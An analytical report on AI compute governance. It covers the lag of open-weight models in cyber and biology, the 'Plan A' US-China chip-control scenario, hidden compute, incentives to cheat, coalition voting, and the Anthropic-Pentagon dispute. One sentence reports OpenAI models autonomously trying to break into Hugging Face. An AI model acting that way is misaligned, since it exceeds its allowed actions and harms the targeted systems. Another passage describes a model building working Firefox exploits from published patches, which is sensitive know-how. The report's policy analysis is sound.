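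A company can also decide not to publish a model. This may protect the public only until another capable developer publishes one. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an alliance of intelligence agencies from five English-speaking countries, issued a warning about AI and cyberattack. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep such capabilities from malicious actors, and agrees that they can't.

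### Biology

Open-weight models are also close behind closed ones in biology, according to published evaluations, but fewer evaluations cover biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks whose answers people could use for good or harm.

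A high score on such tasks doesn't show that someone with the model could make a weapon, because they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model cannot supply by itself. SaferAI's finding also comes only from tests of a model, whereas the cyber evidence includes real attacks.

Biology also has specialised models, such as those trained on proteins. Developers can leave dangerous data out of these models' training, much as Moonshot did with data on cyberattacks. In October 2026 AISI found that this was effective for open-weight protein models and mostly spared their other abilities. But the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

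### Does the lead leave time to defend?

Defenders get access to the strongest models before comparable open-weight models are available to everyone, and AISI describes this interval as preparation time. Pilz and colleagues suggested that defenders could use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them.

There is good evidence that defenders have started using AI to find and fix flaws. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne credited AI with speeding up both the search for flaws and their repair. AISI has used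 leading models to look for configuration errors on its own research platform.

Publishing a model helps defenders who have little compute as well as attackers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, though it took real effort, according to The Decoder.

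The number of repairs is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws remain. A thousand repairs could be most of the total or a small part of it, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a defender is safe only after finding nearly all of them. When Horne spoke, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws. The NCSC reported a rise three weeks later, but it involved old weaknesses, which better software from the large companies may do little to remove.

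Repairs can even help attackers, because open software projects often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the correction to learn what was wrong. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with the web browser Firefox, producing working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had the fix. Against such attacks, a lead of several months helps only if the update arrives within days.

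Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Horne is more hopeful about the longer term. The Record quotes him as saying that the ability of leading models to find flaws "can ultimately be a good thing" for security, provided that defenders adopt the models effectively.

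In December, AISI found that open-weight models had become more capable but that their lag had broadly held since July. Defenders therefore get a few months' notice of each new capability, and organisations that take longer than that to replace old software or secure their accounts will be unprepared for it.

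## How long could near-total control of compute hold back the rest?

A coalition without China faces a rival that can train large models with about 10% of the world's compute. If China joined, the coalition could try to control nearly all of it. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed plan for this, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The plan is a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

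Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the plan, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The authors expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, they assume that a government that signed the deal is using the missing 1.5% to build military AI. By their calculation, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

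Rodriguez and Cox give a similar share in their podcast summary of the authors' case. They say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and that the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

### How much compute would stay hidden?

In the scenario branch where China cheats, the hidden project has roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of those are used for AI research. The world total is plausible because growing tenfold from the April 2026 stock would require slightly slower growth than the recent 2.6-fold a year.

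However, 500,000 is only 0.25% of 200 million, well below the 1.5% that Alexander mentions. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of 200 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project. The hidden project in the cheating branch is therefore fairly small, and Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's range.

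Alexander's wording also allows a smaller figure for hidden compute. He writes in one place that the authors can find 98.5% of existing chips, and in another that China has hidden 1.5% of its own compute. If China held 8% of the world's compute before the deal, 1.5% of China's share would be only 240,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why the amount matters more than the share

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that even if governments can track most chips, the untracked ones may be enough for a large training run. Half a million H100s running at full speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in under two hours.

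Smuggling shows how the same chips can look like a large or a small problem. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China was about 4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If all those chips still worked in 2029, they would be only 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million, yet they could do as many calculations as before. (They probably belong to many different buyers, so they are not a single hidden project.)

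Plan A would make the hidden share of compute even smaller, because it lets the world's compute grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. Half a million hidden chips would then be at most 0.0025% of the total. That growth helps only where the outcome depends on relative capability. The estimate of a decade is for a hidden project to gain a decisive advantage, so the project might become dangerous in other ways sooner.

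### Why more than a decade?

Simple arithmetic gives much shorter times. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 400-fold gap closes in about 5.5 years, and if it falls tenfold, in 2.6 years. Other comparisons make the gap smaller:

| Comparison | Gap | Years to close it at 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 hidden, against the world's 200 million | 400 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
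| 500,000 hidden, against the 100 million used for AI research | 200 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 million hidden, against 200 million | 133 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 million hidden (1.5%), against 200 million | 67 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| The authors' comparison with the leading AI companies before the deal | 30 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

This is how long a hidden project would take to reach the level the leaders were at when the deal began. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have to go well beyond that level and then turn its better AI into military or economic power.

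On the other hand, a government that signed the deal would already be partway to superintelligence. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, yet the hidden project seems to reach it only around 2044. The reader asked why a year of work would take the hidden project more than ten years.

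The authors replied that compute drives progress and the hidden project has very little of it. A year of research on 100 million H100-equivalents uses as much computation as 200 years on 500,000. The 200-year figure exaggerates the handicap, because competing companies repeat much of one another's work. If the project had 30 times less compute than the leading companies, it would need 30 years to match one year of their computation. The authors' estimate is shorter than either figure, which makes sense if the project's methods improve over time.

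The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how fast those methods improve. Under the simple formula, a 400-fold gap would hold others back for at least ten years only if the compute needed fell by no more than 1.8-fold a year. The usual estimates of the present rate start at about threefold a year.

Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress. Under the plan, AI improves mainly because companies add compute, while regulators hold back new algorithms and ban the most dangerous research. Plan A prefers this because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Companies must also publish the algorithms they develop, though not their models' parameters. Plan A calls this "total research transparency" and expects it to discourage investment in new methods, since competitors could use them immediately.

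Publication also gives the hidden project every method that companies are still allowed to develop, so the plan limits leaks mainly by reducing the number of discoveries. According to a comment on the announcement, one author conceded on a podcast that regulation would have to cause most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress, because transparency alone would not be enough.

Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. He imagined an agency with 200 staff trying to judge a slightly better training dataset from India while companies elsewhere copied it. At that limit, if the compute needed would otherwise fall threefold a year, it would fall 1.7-fold instead, and a 400-fold gap would last 11 years. If it would otherwise fall tenfold a year, it would fall 3.2-fold, and the gap would last about five years. The plan's decade is therefore much more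 plausible under the lower estimate.

Even a successful slowdown would eventually end. Alexander accepts that a deal of this kind becomes impossible if someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, because anyone might be hiding a few suitable machines. If such a laboratory has 16 H100-equivalents, the gap between that and 200 million would close in 27 years if it narrowed 1.8-fold a year, in 15 years at threefold and in seven at tenfold. Alexander wants the world to get what it needs from the deal before then.

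### A method that needs little compute

These calculations assume steady progress, but a single discovery could end the delay early. A critic on the announcement thread expects researchers to find and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. He wants governments to restrict AI knowledge as they restricted radar and nuclear secrets, which is almost the opposite of making companies publish their algorithms.

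Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but that he was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to impose them. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the US and Chinese governments had the algorithm, since each could then run it without the other knowing. The critic conceded that secrecy would only gain time.

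The authors consider such a discovery unlikely. People have thought about more brain-like designs for a long time without success, and big jumps that work with little compute have been rare. Their view is supported by evidence that many past gains were largest at large scale. But this record comes mostly from human researchers, and AI now does part of the research. The authors estimate a chance of around 10% that a hidden project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040.

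### What if the deal breaks?

Adding compute keeps the hidden project small by comparison, but in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that it could also speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The deal would hold the explosion back while compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

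The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it might take a day. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, extra compute won't bring its first result sooner. This makes the one-day estimate hard to believe, but an explosion only ten times faster would still be over in about five weeks.

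One proposal is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular messages from the rival government.

Davidson doubts that a government could detect a violation and respond within days, and he worries even more that it would choose not to respond. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation discourages each side from attacking, but this plan depends on the victim of a violation attacking and accepting the loss of its own data centres. Enforcing the deal would weaken China's position relative to the United States. By 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except what they had put into protected storage.

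Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop adding compute and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less compute to fuel an explosion, but better algorithms would be more likely to reach hidden projects. He is unsure which is safer. He would start by limiting compute because governments could add data centres later but would find it hard to destroy valuable ones.

A commenter on the original announcement suggested going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips might give a large advantage in a world without data centres, though they give little in a world full of them.

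*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic of the plan, calls Davidson's criticism constructive. It argues that a race after the deal would be easier to manage than the present one because governments would have mechanisms for slowing down. But Davidson's main doubt is whether governments would use them.

### What the inspectors have to take on trust

Alexander describes the deal as "trustless", meaning that each side could safely sign it even if it expected the other to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of how much compute they had, the monitoring equipment and the people who settled disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

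The problem with the first declarations is especially serious for the 98.5% figure. Inspectors can't calculate what share of the chips they have found without an estimate of how many exist. Sales and production records help, but the remaining 1.5% is so small that even modest errors in those records matter.

Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist yet. Alexander thinks they could be ready in one to two years. The authors expect that better lie detectors and new ways to audit AI without exposing private data would make them very confident by 2040 that no hidden project existed. Until then they would be less sure, though they think a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very probably be noticed.

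Friedman reports that the authors see about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. By their estimates, this is far more likely than a hidden project building AI that surpasses top human experts without being detected.

### Which losses are permanent?

If a deal like Plan A failed, governments might want to try again. Whether they could would depend on what had happened in the meantime. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

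| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less training compute or gain more from running longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can keep itself running without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers |
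| Reversible | Unreliable monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. Governments can find and switch off chips, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method. They also cannot prove to a rival that they have deleted a model, because developers make many copies during ordinary training. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a single commercial drive.

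Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build a model that could. An AI that automates AI research would therefore qualify even if it were otherwise harmless. Once such a model existed, a coalition would also have to monitor the small clusters that could run it.

Hardware can be easier to recover. A government that had put many chips in secret facilities could still declare them if it changed its mind. But Barnett thinks the spread of chips to very many owners might be irreversible in practice, because someone would have to find all the chips. The number of chips in smaller countries is already growing rapidly.

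Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett wants governments to act before they see a clear warning. He recommends that they find existing stockpiles now, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent compute from large data centres instead of buying chips.

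## Would the coalition act as one?

A coalition can use a compute majority only as far as its members agree to, and companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five could form a majority without any government taking part. Google had about a quarter of the world's compute, so if it stayed out, the other four would have only about 46%.

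A rule would not affect these companies equally. A ceiling on training runs would directly restrict Google and Meta, which train large models of their own. Oracle mostly rents its chips to others, so it would lose money only if its customers needed fewer chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

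The table shows how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column compares each figure with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
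| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | not given | 38% |

Epoch AI had already concluded in May that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute. However, the figure of 16 million assumes that buyers take three months to install new chips. If they take six, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used about half of them. Much of the remaining compute is used to recommend posts and advertisements or to run smaller developers' models.

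Compute may soon become more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years.

### A concentrated minority against a scattered majority

A country's total compute is a poor measure of the size of its largest AI project if the chips are split among many companies. The AI Futures Project made this point when explaining an earlier scenario, using figures from 2024. The United States had five times as much AI compute as China, but Google, the American company with the most, had only about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had 5 to 10%. China's chips were also divided among companies, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

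In the scenario, China gathers two thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20% of the world's compute, so it has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project, although the national totals have not changed.

China's share of world compute is now nearer 10%. Based on the world total at the end of 2025, two thirds of that share would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. But OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, which left about 900,000 for research and training. A Chinese project that served no customers could therefore have matched OpenAI's research and training compute.

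Such a project would need Chinese companies to give up chips they use for their own products. Epoch AI stresses that chips it counts as Chinese-owned do not necessarily belong to the Chinese government. The United States could also respond by pooling its own compute, which would restore most of its advantage.

### Votes are not the same as power

Suppose four coalition members, A, B, C and D, vote in proportion to their compute. They have 35, 30, 20 and 15 votes, and a decision needs 51. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning groups that would lose without that member.

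| Winning group | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 65 | A, B |
| A, C | 55 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 85 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 65 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | none |

A is decisive five times, B and C three times each, and D once. B has 50% more compute than C but no more power, because any winning group that includes B would still win if C took B's place. D has almost half as many votes as A but only a fifth of A's power.

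No rule yet gives governments or companies votes according to their compute, and China would have little reason to accept one. Under such a rule, the United States would have about 72 of every 82 votes in a coalition with China, so it would win every simple-majority decision however China voted. If each country had a veto instead, every decision would need both countries' agreement, and the American advantage in compute would bring no extra voting power.

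### Can a government command the compute on its soil?

Counting all the chips in the United States as American assumes that the government could direct the companies that own or use them. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested part of this assumption in 2026. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions on the use of its AI, covering lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions.

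On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could instead have wound down its business with Anthropic in the ordinary way. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's chips, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban on contractors could have cut off much of Anthropic's compute.

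The courts disagreed about whether the government could do this. A California judge blocked the measures in March while the case continued. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the court ruled in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under another law, the Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged that designation before a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it, citing the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

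On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, but Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful military uses.

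The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products, but it does not make Anthropic lift its restrictions. The government's main threat was to cut the company off from customers and suppliers. That could reduce the compute Anthropic uses, but it would not let the government direct how that compute is used. A government might go further and seize data centres or models, which this dispute did not test.

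The US government's arrangement with the wider industry is voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes in *What's In A Name?* that companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about a third of the world's compute, are not among the six. The six companies' commitments cover how each manages its own risks and do not address what the government may do with their chips.

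### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A coalition that included China would need an agreement between governments that still treat each other as rivals. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

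Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither side put that agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

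Scher and colleagues sketch how the two countries might reach MIRI's treaty in stages. They would start with a joint declaration and early work on chip tracking. They would then set up secure communication between officials, make confidential disclosures about data centres, and give advance notice of large training runs. Limits and inspections would follow only after that.

By early December 2026, the reported talks had produced general statements and plans to keep talking, which match the easiest parts of the first two stages. No reported commitment covers chips, training runs or inspections. Meanwhile, the United States was tightening its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips.

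### Deciding together, and leaving

The ruling council of MIRI's proposed coalition would at first include only the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Both would have to approve amendments, the appointment of the director who runs the technical staff, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where someone suspects a violation. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Either council member could also block an extension of the director's emergency limits on training beyond 30 days.

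Washington or Beijing could therefore veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly guard against this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations. A treaty member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could also take protective action without a vote, and the council would review it afterwards. But the council could not settle a dispute between the United States and China over whether one of them was cheating. The accuser would have to tolerate the suspected project, leave the treaty or act alone against a nuclear power.

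Members of the mining pool GHash.IO could take their machines elsewhere within minutes. A country could leave MIRI's treaty only if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk and gave 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be a target of protective action.

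These terms are much stricter than usual. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice of withdrawal. But a government that wants to leave to build superintelligence has the least reason to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear programme. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave these out of the draft.

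### When would cheating pay?

A state might cheat on an agreement because it hopes to win the AI race, or because it fears that its rival is already cheating. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model of two states to ask when an agreement would hold despite these motives.

If both states keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the agreement, and they race. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *p* the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. The expected value of cheating is then *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, and a state does better by keeping the agreement if

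*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating then pays only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. The result depends heavily on how much a state values victory:

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
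| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is sure to win any race that avoids catastrophe. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/*W*, which follows from their own condition only when *W* is 2.)

Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%, because the other state would start racing almost at once, so they consider a stable agreement plausible. But they admit that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe such as nuclear war, which makes racing more attractive than their model implies. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to 68%.

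The model also assumes two equal states, but a large lead in compute changes the calculation. If the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it under the values from the main example, slightly more than the agreement. It would prefer the agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the weaker state offered concessions. The member that gives a coalition most of its compute may therefore have the strongest reason to stay out or leave.

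Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if states only verified one another's behaviour than if the chips themselves enforced the rules. This is because, with verification alone, the victim of cheating can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips, though the resulting race could be very fast. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way round them can race while its rival's chips are still restricted.

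Enforcing the rules through chips raises the problem of vetoes again. If the rules expire unless every government signs an update, one government could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Letting a majority extend the existing rules would remove that threat, but in a group of three, two governments could then refuse together and make demands of the third.
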